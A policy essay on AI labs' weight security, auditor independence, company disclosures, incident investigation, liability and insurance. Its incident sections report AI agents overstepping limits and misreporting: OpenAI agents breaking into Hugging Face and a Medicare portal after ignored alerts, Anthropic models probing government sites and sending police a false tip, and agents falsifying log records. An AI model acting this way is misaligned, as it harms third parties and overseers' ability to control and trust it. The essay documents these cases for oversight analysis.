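Companies often say that publishing details of their security would help attackers, but this is true of only some details. If the company in the worked case announced that stealing its weights over the network would take at least 100 days, a thief would learn that the job is slow but would have no way to make it faster, and might give up.

Now suppose it also announced that an alarm sounds whenever unexplained traffic exceeds 50 kilobytes a second. A thief could send 49 kilobytes a second without setting off the alarm and have the whole file in about 236 days. The limit on outgoing data still works when the thief knows about it, but the alarm works only if the thief doesn't know the threshold.

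Cryptographers have long relied on a similar distinction. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system except the key. A company should likewise be able to publish anything that doesn't help an attacker get past a defence. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute favours as much openness as possible about test results, but would withhold sensitive details such as data on cyberattacks and methods for bypassing a model's safeguards.

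Publishing security levels might show thieves which company is the weakest, though a capable intelligence agency can probably find this out from former employees and suppliers. Customers and legislators usually can't, so secrecy mainly keeps the information from the people who could press the company to improve. Telling companies their ratings early enough to fix the worst problems before publication would reduce the risk.

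### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be gentle. Current rules and proposals deal with this in different ways. The AEF-1 standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI:

| | Illinois's SB 315 | AEF-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it | Brundage and colleagues' own proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company chooses and pays the auditor, and the fee can't depend on the result. | The fee can't depend on the result. | The fee can't depend on the result. From AAL-3 up, the money must come from someone other than the company. |
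| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. | The auditor discloses conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. | The lead auditor may not own the company's shares directly, and other team members disclose theirs. People wait before moving between the two sides. |
| Access | The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, though sometimes only on the company's premises and without taking notes. | The auditor discloses any limits on access. | Access grows with the level of audit, until it covers every system, decision and person. |

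The rule about fees is necessary but too weak, because a company can pay the full fee for a harsh report and hire a different auditor the following year. The ban on shares is hard to apply because many people who understand advanced AI used to work for the leading companies and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would let such people do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares.

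In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's income. An auditor that worked only for leading AI companies, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients to stay under 15 per cent and ten to reach 10 per cent. There may not be that many leading AI companies, in which case the auditor would have to take other kinds of clients as well, or regulators would have to accept a higher limit.

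A company can also weaken an audit by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor should then draw an unfavourable conclusion, unless the company has a good reason for refusing. Financial auditors do something similar when they can't get the records they need. Under this rule, a company that wouldn't let anyone trace its cables could not get credit for having only one exit.

Insurers, instead of the companies, could pay for audits, or the companies could pay into a common fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options, because there is little evidence about which works best. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, in which Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for pollution auditors at about half of the factories they studied. The auditors received a fixed fee from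 a common fund and were assigned to factories at random, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported pollution much more honestly than those under the old rules, and the factories they audited polluted less.

The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much the payment mattered. Repeating a security audit is also harder than repeating a smoke measurement. Even so, the whole set of rules would suit AI companies, and it would be fairly cheap to run because there are few of them. An independent body should assign the auditors, rather than a government department, because officials could send a lenient auditor to a friendly company, just as companies can now choose lenient auditors for themselves.

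## What leading companies have shown, and a reasonable minimum

No independent body yet assigns security auditors to AI companies, so each company largely decides what to show and to whom. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have made very different choices.

### Which attackers each company claims to stop

Anthropic has been the clearest about which attackers it tries to stop. In August 2026 it published a report on the risks of its models, which a security blogger summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The company aims its protections at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not at sophisticated insiders or state attackers that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic admits that it could not stop those attackers, and says that no other leading developer could either.

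AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, compared most of the other leading companies in 2025. That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains that the companies responded by filtering dangerous answers. But anyone who steals a model's weights can switch the filters off, so the filters protect the public only if the company also prevents theft.

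| Company | Attackers it says it can stop | Published support | What it says about falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | Ten named controls, some with caveats blacked out | It promises to delay its most capable models only if it is clearly ahead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards. |
| OpenAI (2025–2026) | None named | General descriptions, and mention of a yearly independent audit | It will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, but may lower its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them. |
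| Google DeepMind (2025) | Those that SL2 covers | A statement that it has reached SL2 | Its security levels are recommendations, and it may not follow them if other companies don't. |
| Meta (2025) | None named | A promise to prevent theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | It will stop developing a model that poses a critical risk. |
| xAI (2025) | "A motivated non-state actor" | A statement without evidence | It claims no exemption because of competitors. |

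The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are more than a year old, and those companies may have improved since.

DeepMind's modest claim is more useful than xAI's bold one because RAND has published what SL2 involves, so an examiner could check whether DeepMind has reached it. AI Lab Watch believed DeepMind but thought SL2 too weak for a model that might help to make weapons. It found xAI's claim very implausible, partly because even Google doesn't claim so much. On the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations. A leak of conversations is weak evidence about how well a company guards its weights, but xAI offered no evidence for its claim.

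### Anthropic's promise, from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, a level on a different scale from RAND's. In October 2024 it described the security measures it planned for this level. Several people would have to approve any access to the weights. Specialists would search the offices for hidden listening devices. The company would also plant fake weights files so that it could detect anyone who opened one.

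On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its security standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but after the change it excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had recruited. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with these protections, and described the protections in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

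AI Lab Watch called the exclusion dubious. The exclusion applied to staff who could request access to the systems that process the weights, probably many people, and an outsider who hacked one of these staff members could get the same access. AI Lab Watch presumed that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one.

Anthropic gave a different reason in the policy's list of changes, though not in reply to AI Lab Watch. It was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which it thought more likely to happen through a trick that gets past the filters than through theft. Few employees were capable of stealing the weights, either. The argument has a gap, because one dishonest employee could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded copy.

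Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a broad commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The company also planned a later standard, ASL-4, that would protect model weights against theft by states.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In the July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company still promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, counts this among the promises Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do. But Anthropic now treats protection against states, at roughly SL4, as a recommendation for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following it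 alone.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore promises a delay only when it has a significant lead or when all its competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

AI Lab Watch pointed out in 2025 that the old promise already let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor moved ahead without similar safeguards, as long as Anthropic said so publicly. The rewritten policy made this exception the normal rule. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that a company that only has to convince itself can always do so, and that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain.

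Competition is a good reason not to promise an indefinite pause, but not to put off security work that doesn't slow research.

### Dated goals in place of fixed levels

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has published a roadmap of safety goals with deadlines and reports whether it meets them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records what became of two ambitious security projects that began in April 2026.

The first project was a small-scale version of Anthropic's research work under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical protections. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase, a list of parts with estimated costs, by 15 May. It postponed this to 30 September because it wanted the staff to work on more ordinary improvements. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how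 much such networks would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical protections.

The postponement made sense if the ordinary improvements closed easier routes for a thief. The scepticism matters more because the draft SL5 standard depends on an isolated network.

The second project checks that a model's answers come from the weights the company approved, which would reveal whether someone had secretly altered the model. Anthropic has a working prototype on its live service. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal model traffic, which has caught one rare, harmless fault.

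Anthropic's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres to this goal. But the company says that security depends on the weakest link. If the list had twenty items and Anthropic finished sixteen, it would meet the goal, and a thief could still get in through a weakness that one of the other four was meant to fix.

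The deadline may also come too late. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. That capability is one of the points at which it recommends SL4 to the industry. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but says it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

In the August report, Anthropic explained why it expects theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. Its attackers are getting better tools, because AI models are improving faster than defences. And as the company makes distillation and anonymous misuse harder, stealing the file becomes more attractive by comparison.

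### How far outsiders have checked Anthropic

The ten controls in the August report include a limit on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, a list of permitted programs, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so a reader can't tell whether the limit on outgoing data has a known exception.

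At least 200 employees receive the full report and can object to it. An outside reviewer must see it only if a model has passed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions would prevent readers of the public version from judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help oversee the company, can also request an outside review. It did not request one for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

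Earlier outside work shows what such a review could achieve. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic shared unpublished material about its February report. METR still concluded, and published, that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own models, and found several new weaknesses. Neither exercise tested the defences around the weights.

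Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own policy, but the review covers only its procedures. The company's criteria for reviewers of its risk reports include experience in testing models for dangerous abilities but not expertise in computer security, so a reviewer could meet them and still be unable to judge whether a thief could reach the file.

### OpenAI's six measures and GPT-6 Astra

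OpenAI set out its own plan in 2024, as six measures for protecting advanced AI infrastructure:

- Trusted computing for AI chips.
- Guaranteed isolation of networks and customers.
- Better operational and physical security for data centres.
- Audits designed for AI.
- AI tools for defenders.
- Resilience, redundancy and research.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) repeated all six measures and described some of the company's current practices. OpenAI gave access to unreleased weights only to people whose jobs required it. It had a team for insider threats, hired the security firm SpecterOps to carry out realistic attacks, and had an independent auditor examine its security at least once a year. A board committee oversaw the work. But OpenAI gave no deadline for any of the six measures and no results from the attacks or audits.

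OpenAI's safety policy has promised more, committing the company to publish summaries of the findings of its internal and independent audits, as AI Lab Watch noted in 2025. AI Lab Watch doubted this commitment because, it said, OpenAI had ignored similar ones before. It also found the policy's security requirements too vague for anyone to tell easily whether the company met them.

In August 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, and that the company had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes some of the new safeguards: OpenAI isolated its most advanced research more strongly, monitored everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required a test of the model's behaviour before wider use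 inside the company.

The stronger isolation continues the second of the 2024 measures. Most of the other changes are meant to catch a misbehaving model rather than a thief, which is understandable after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, doesn't mention trusted chips or physical security. His article is about policy, so the omission doesn't mean OpenAI has dropped them. But because the six measures came without deadlines or tests, outsiders can't easily tell which ones OpenAI has completed.

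The pause is better evidence of commitment than either list, since it cost OpenAI time on its most valuable model.

### Outside estimates

Outsiders have only informal estimates of where the companies fall on RAND's scale. In May 2025, Thiergart put most of them between SL2 and SL3, adding that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work and that some were much lower. She helps lead the SL5 Task Force, which works with the industry, so she is probably better informed than most outsiders, but she did not name the companies or describe her evidence.

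Later that year, AI Lab Watch guessed from what the companies had published that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. This method favours a company that writes well about its security over one that says little. The two estimates roughly agree, but both are more than a year old, and neither shows how well any company would resist the criminals or insiders it faces today.

Even a company with excellent security would struggle to prove it. AI Lab Watch argues that this worsens the competitive problem, because companies that can't see each other's defences will suspect each other of cutting corners.

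### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting independent "embedded evaluators" work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI.

Anthropic has said the evaluators will get deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders usually have. In describing that access, it doesn't mention the defences around the model weights. An evaluator brought in to study how a model behaves might not ask who can copy its weights, or might lack the expertise to judge the answer.

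On 19 October Anthropic gave itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including who would pay them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. The roadmap doesn't name any evaluators or say when they will arrive. Since Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment, the scope of OpenAI's commitment may depend on terms Anthropic hasn't published yet. Both companies could settle the question about security by giving at least one evaluator the right to inspect any system that holds weights.

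### A reasonable minimum

The record supports five demands on any company whose AI model is near the limit of current capability. The author inferred these demands from the record, and they are not an existing standard.

First, a company should name the attackers it expects to stop and those it doesn't, and say which models and sites the claim covers. This takes almost no effort, and Anthropic's list gives a thief little help. The attackers a company expects to stop should include at least the insiders and professional criminals named in the European Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter, so all four have accepted this standard in Europe. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is hard to reconcile with that standard.

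The minimum can't reasonably require one company to keep out the most capable states. AI Lab Watch thinks only SL5 would be adequate for models that greatly speed up AI research, but says even a careful company shouldn't adopt it alone. It suggests that each company instead state what security would be right if there were no competition, and admit how far it falls short. That would clearly show legislators what an industry-wide rule should require.

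Second, an independent party with computer security expertise should see the full security case for the weights, including every caveat the company redacts from the public version. METR has already handled Anthropic's unpublished material, so secrecy is not a good reason to refuse. By Brundage and colleagues' price estimates, an audit with useful access would cost $1 million or more.

Third, the company should face a realistic attack every year. The attackers should start with an ordinary employee's login, try to steal a dummy weights file, and register the exercise with the reviewer beforehand so that the company can't hide a bad result. RAND assumes a budget of up to $1 million for an attack by ten professionals, though good ones may charge more. Whether or not the attack succeeded, it would show how quickly the company's staff notice an intruder.

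The audit and the exercise might together cost $2 million to $3 million a year. For the firm in the earlier example, which spends $69 million on security, that is an increase of about 3 or 4 per cent. It would take up a much larger share of a small developer's budget, so the minimum should apply only to the most capable models.

Fourth, the company should publish a summary that includes its failures: how far the testers got, how long the company took to notice, and whether it has fixed the problem. It can wait until the repair is finished so that the summary doesn't help a thief. A stronger objection is that a company that discloses its failures may look worse than a competitor that doesn't. But disclosure can also earn trust. In August Anthropic disclosed several embarrassing lapses, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought slightly better of the company because it had revealed so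 much that it could have kept quiet.

Finally, the company should state in advance what it will do if it misses its target. This is the most expensive demand, since any serious consequence would delay the company's work. The consequence should become stricter the longer the weakness remains. Until it repaired the weakness, the company would put no further copies of the weights on the affected systems. If it had not finished within, say, 60 days, it would also stop training more capable models there. An automatic halt to all work would be too severe, and a company that feared one would choose an easy target.

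If a company still decides to carry on because a competitor is close behind, it should have to say so publicly, give its reasons, and publish the reviewer's opinion of them. OpenAI's 2025 policy already required the company to admit publicly that it was lowering its safeguards in response to a competitor before it did so. The policy also required OpenAI to remain better protected than that competitor, which OpenAI can't show unless an independent party examines both companies.

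That problem is a reason to legally require all leading companies to meet the minimum at once. Lehane wants Congress to require independent assessments and stronger cybersecurity, and Anthropic says in its policy that outside bodies should judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. Both companies could adopt the first four demands without waiting for a law, because none requires delaying a model.

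## What happens after a security failure

A company could meet all five demands and still suffer a break-in. The people it harmed would then need to know what had happened and who would pay. Four cases show how companies and governments have dealt with this so far:

| | OpenAI's internal messages | Google's AI secrets | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | In 2023 a hacker read staff discussions about the company's technology. | From 2022 Linwei Ding, an engineer, copied files about AI chips and data centres. | In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke in during a test. | In June 2026 an OpenAI agent obtained non-public statistics and file names. |
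| Who noticed | OpenAI | Google, about 19 months after he began | Hugging Face | OpenAI, nearly eight weeks later |
| Who heard, and when | Staff and the board in April 2023, the public in July 2024 | The FBI within weeks, the public in March 2024 | The public on 16 July, three days after the attack ended | The Australian government on 10 September, the public two weeks later |
| Who investigated | OpenAI | Google and the FBI | Both companies, security firms and outside AI researchers | Government agencies and a parliamentary inquiry |
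| Who paid | OpenAI, as far as is known | Google, which lost the secrets | Each company for its own repairs, as far as is known | OpenAI for its own review, taxpayers for the government's |
| What changed | OpenAI announced nothing at the time. | A jury convicted Ding. | OpenAI tightened its rules for stopping tests. | OpenAI promised faster notice, and Australia began considering a reporting law. |

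### The intrusion at OpenAI and the theft from Google

In 2023, a hacker entered an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, but not the systems where the company builds its models. Executives did not disclose the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no customer data. They believed the hacker was acting alone, and they did not tell the FBI either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, then warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 and denies that the warning was the reason. The public learned of the breach from The New York Times, more than a year after it happened. Without an outside investigation, nobody else can say whether the executives were right that the hacker acted alone.

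Google involved the FBI, but it nearly missed the theft. In December 2023 it caught Ding, one of its engineers, uploading files while he was in China, and accepted his signed assurance that he had kept nothing. Later that month it learned that he had told investors in Beijing he was the head of a start-up. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The verdict may deter other engineers, but it doesn't settle whether anyone else has a copy of the files.

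### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the July attack before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had hired forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face. It told the public a day later.

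OpenAI had warnings for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The company made repairs and restarted its tests on 7 July, and the attack began four days later.

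Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better monitoring would help with the signs that nobody saw, but it would not have solved the problem in June, when people saw the alert and decided to carry on.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would have required staff to pause the test if someone had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Hugging Face has arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

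### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that the government gave parliament in November:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. | 0 |
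| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline. | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it. | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. He now thought it better "to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He is right, because anyone else could have used the same weakness during the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email.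 A two-line warning in August would have let the agency close the portal.

The government was slow too. Its AI Safety Institute heard only after a minister's aide pointed out that people would ask when the institute had been told. An official also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A company and a government that are both embarrassed by a breach can easily agree to keep it quiet, so a reporting law should also set a deadline for telling the public.

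The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records. It also reports that the minister wants the data moved to a better-protected site. Kwon apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing tests back to November 2025. The review costs more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. A taskforce is considering whether anyone broke the law and whether to involve the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

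Other laboratories have had similar failures in tests. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites and that one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

### Who should investigate

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers study its agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the range of dates and could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected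 some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the researchers back twice to see more data. But the company's response was outside their scope, so they could not find out why staff let the tests continue after the June alert.

In July, METR, where two of the three work, had published its own ideas about such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. A narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

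Aviation has a better arrangement than investigation at the company's invitation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents independently of the aviation regulator. It can demand evidence, and it decides what to publish. Airlines and manufacturers lend it experts but do not write its conclusions. Its reports can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which keeps the inquiry into causes separate from disputes over compensation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation and other safety-critical fields also collect reports of near misses. OpenAI's June alert would have made a useful near-miss report.

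Aviation also has an international rule that the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, with the manufacturer's country taking part. A similar rule for AI would have given Australia a claim to OpenAI's records. Instead, Australia's signals intelligence agency had to wait five days for a call with the company's security team in San Francisco.

The comparison with air-crash investigation fails in several ways. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a company may never notice that someone has copied its weights. Investigators can generally trust a flight recorder, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records examined. The records were also so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they called "often-unreliable". And AI companies, unlike airlines, have to worry that someone will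 exploit a published fault before they can repair it.

These differences affect how investigators should work, but they don't justify letting the company choose the questions. A permanent body with legal access and its own technical staff could keep secrets and still decide what to examine. Lau and colleagues report that members of the House of Representatives have formed a caucus that plans to assess AI incidents through its members' contacts. However, a caucus cannot compel anyone to give evidence.

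### The Senate and FTC inquiries

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 9 September. He called the decision to continue testing "reckless" and asked the company to answer 16 questions by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that he also complained that the outside researchers could not question the model behind 95 per cent of the attack activity. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models' risks. A spokesman responded to both senators by pointing to the report OpenAI had already published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*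 (2026).

Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) expected little from the inquiry. House members had asked for the company's incident logs by 24 August but received only some of them, a week late. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the delay is a fair reason for doubt. Hawley will also lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so the inquiry's future depends on his successor.

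In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas demanding documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and the agency also plans to question executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

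Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus*, citing Bloomberg, reports that past FTC cases over computer security led to billions of dollars in settlements, but that investigations can also end without action. The agency's powers fit these incidents awkwardly because it acts against practices that deceive or unfairly harm consumers, and Services Australia is not an ordinary consumer. A misleading claim about safety would be easier to pursue. Neither inquiry appears to have published findings by early December.

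### What a victim has to prove

Regulators can punish a company without compensating anyone, so a victim who wants money usually has to sue. Suppose the hospital in the invented case sues the AI company that left the former engineer's account open. In an ordinary negligence claim, it has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the company owed the hospital reasonable care. The company will reply that it had no dealings with the hospital and that criminals did the damage. Courts sometimes hold a business responsible for a crime it made possible, mainly when it could have foreseen the crime.
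- **Breach:** the company fell short of reasonable care. An open account is good evidence, if the hospital can obtain the records.
- **Cause:** the attack would not have happened without the company's lapse.
- **Damage:** the hospital suffered a loss that the law recognises, such as injured patients.

Causation is hardest to prove when thieves copy a model's weights unnoticed. The original file stays in place, and the company may have deleted the relevant logs before anyone checks them. If a gang then uses the model to attack a hospital network, its computers may be abroad, and investigators can't tell from the attack which copy of which model it used.

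Suppose a gang attacks a hospital using a stolen AI model, and investigators conclude that it was one of four similar models, each from a different company and equally likely. A civil court normally requires a probability above 50 per cent. The hospital can show only a 25 per cent probability that any particular company's model was used, so it loses all four cases even though one of the companies must have lost the model. In 1980 California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem when women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which manufacturer had made it. The court let them claim from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. But all those manufacturers had sold the drug, whereas three of the four AI companies may have done nothing wrong. Any of the four could also argue that the gang could have carried out the same attack with an open-weight model.

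Damage is also hard to establish, because the public has suffered only a risk until someone uses the stolen model. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself to claim damages in federal court. Many American courts also refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. By the time the harm is concrete enough to sue over, it may be too late to trace the theft.

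Hugging Face would have a much easier case because OpenAI has admitted that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's summary says that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, though its technical report says only "could have". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he believes there was no malicious intent. Intent matters for a criminal charge, but a negligence claim does not require malice.

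### Negligence, strict liability and protection for careful firms

Under negligence law, a company pays only if it was careless. It can't excuse poor security just by showing that its competitors are no better. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tug company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios then. But a judge would struggle to decide how much care a company should reasonably take against an attack by a foreign intelligence agency.

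Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The victim does not have to prove carelessness, and the company has a reason to consider whether it should keep a dangerous model at all. But the victim still has to prove that the company caused the harm, and a company that discovers a theft that no one else has noticed has a strong reason to hide it.

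Suppose a theft will lead to $5 billion in damages if the company admits it, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that anyone will trace it otherwise. Silence then costs the company $500 million on average. To make honesty the cheaper choice, the extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed $45 billion, which few companies could pay. If inspections and protected whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, a penalty just above $5 billion would do. (The figures are invented.)

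A third approach reduces liability for companies that meet a recognised standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some data breach lawsuits if their security programme follows a standard such as NIST's. This rewards preparation and makes the law more predictable. But a weak standard would protect companies with poor security, and people harmed by a breach at a company that followed it might get no compensation, so a cap on damages would be fairer than complete immunity.

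The right rule depends on how the harm happened. Strict liability suits harm caused by an escaped agent, because the company started the agent, chose its safeguards and holds the records. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested something close to this for cybersecurity tests that end in real break-ins. Strict liability might discourage some useful tests, but a company that isolates its tests properly would rarely have to pay. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that organisations should protect their websites better. A court could take this into account by reducing the damages if a victim had been careless.

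Negligence is a better rule for theft, because the harm also depends on a criminal or foreign state choosing to do it. A company that had passed an independent audit and withstood a realistic test attack could get a cap on damages, and lose the cap if it delayed telling the people at risk.

### What insurers can cover

A right to compensation is worth little if the company can't pay, so a law could require AI companies to carry insurance. Insurers are good at pricing losses that are frequent and mostly independent of each other. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 2 per cent chance a year of a break-in that costs $5 million. The insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, totalling $100 million. If the break-ins are independent, claims will total between roughly $55 million and $145 million in about 95 per cent of years, so the insurer can set a sensible premium.

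Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that a gang uses a stolen model to attack all 1,000 hospitals at once. That adds only $50 million to the average yearly cost, but the insurer would need $5 billion in the year it happened. There are too few leading AI companies and known thefts for anyone to estimate that chance with confidence.

Cyber insurance commonly covers investigators, lawyers, repairs and lost business after a break-in. Insurers try to exclude disasters that could bankrupt them, above all war. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, citing a war exclusion, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled. From 2023 the Lloyd's of London market required new cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks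 that seriously impair a country's ability to function. War exclusions are also common in property insurance, so data centre owners might not be covered for drone strikes.

A company could therefore be well insured against criminals but have little cover against the states that threaten it most. It might also spend years arguing with its insurer about whether a state was responsible for an attack. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI, so some businesses may lose cover even for ordinary accidents.

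Governments have stepped in when private insurers withdrew. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to share the cost of very large insured losses from terrorism. If a law required AI companies to insure against catastrophe, they might be unable to buy that insurance without similar government backing.

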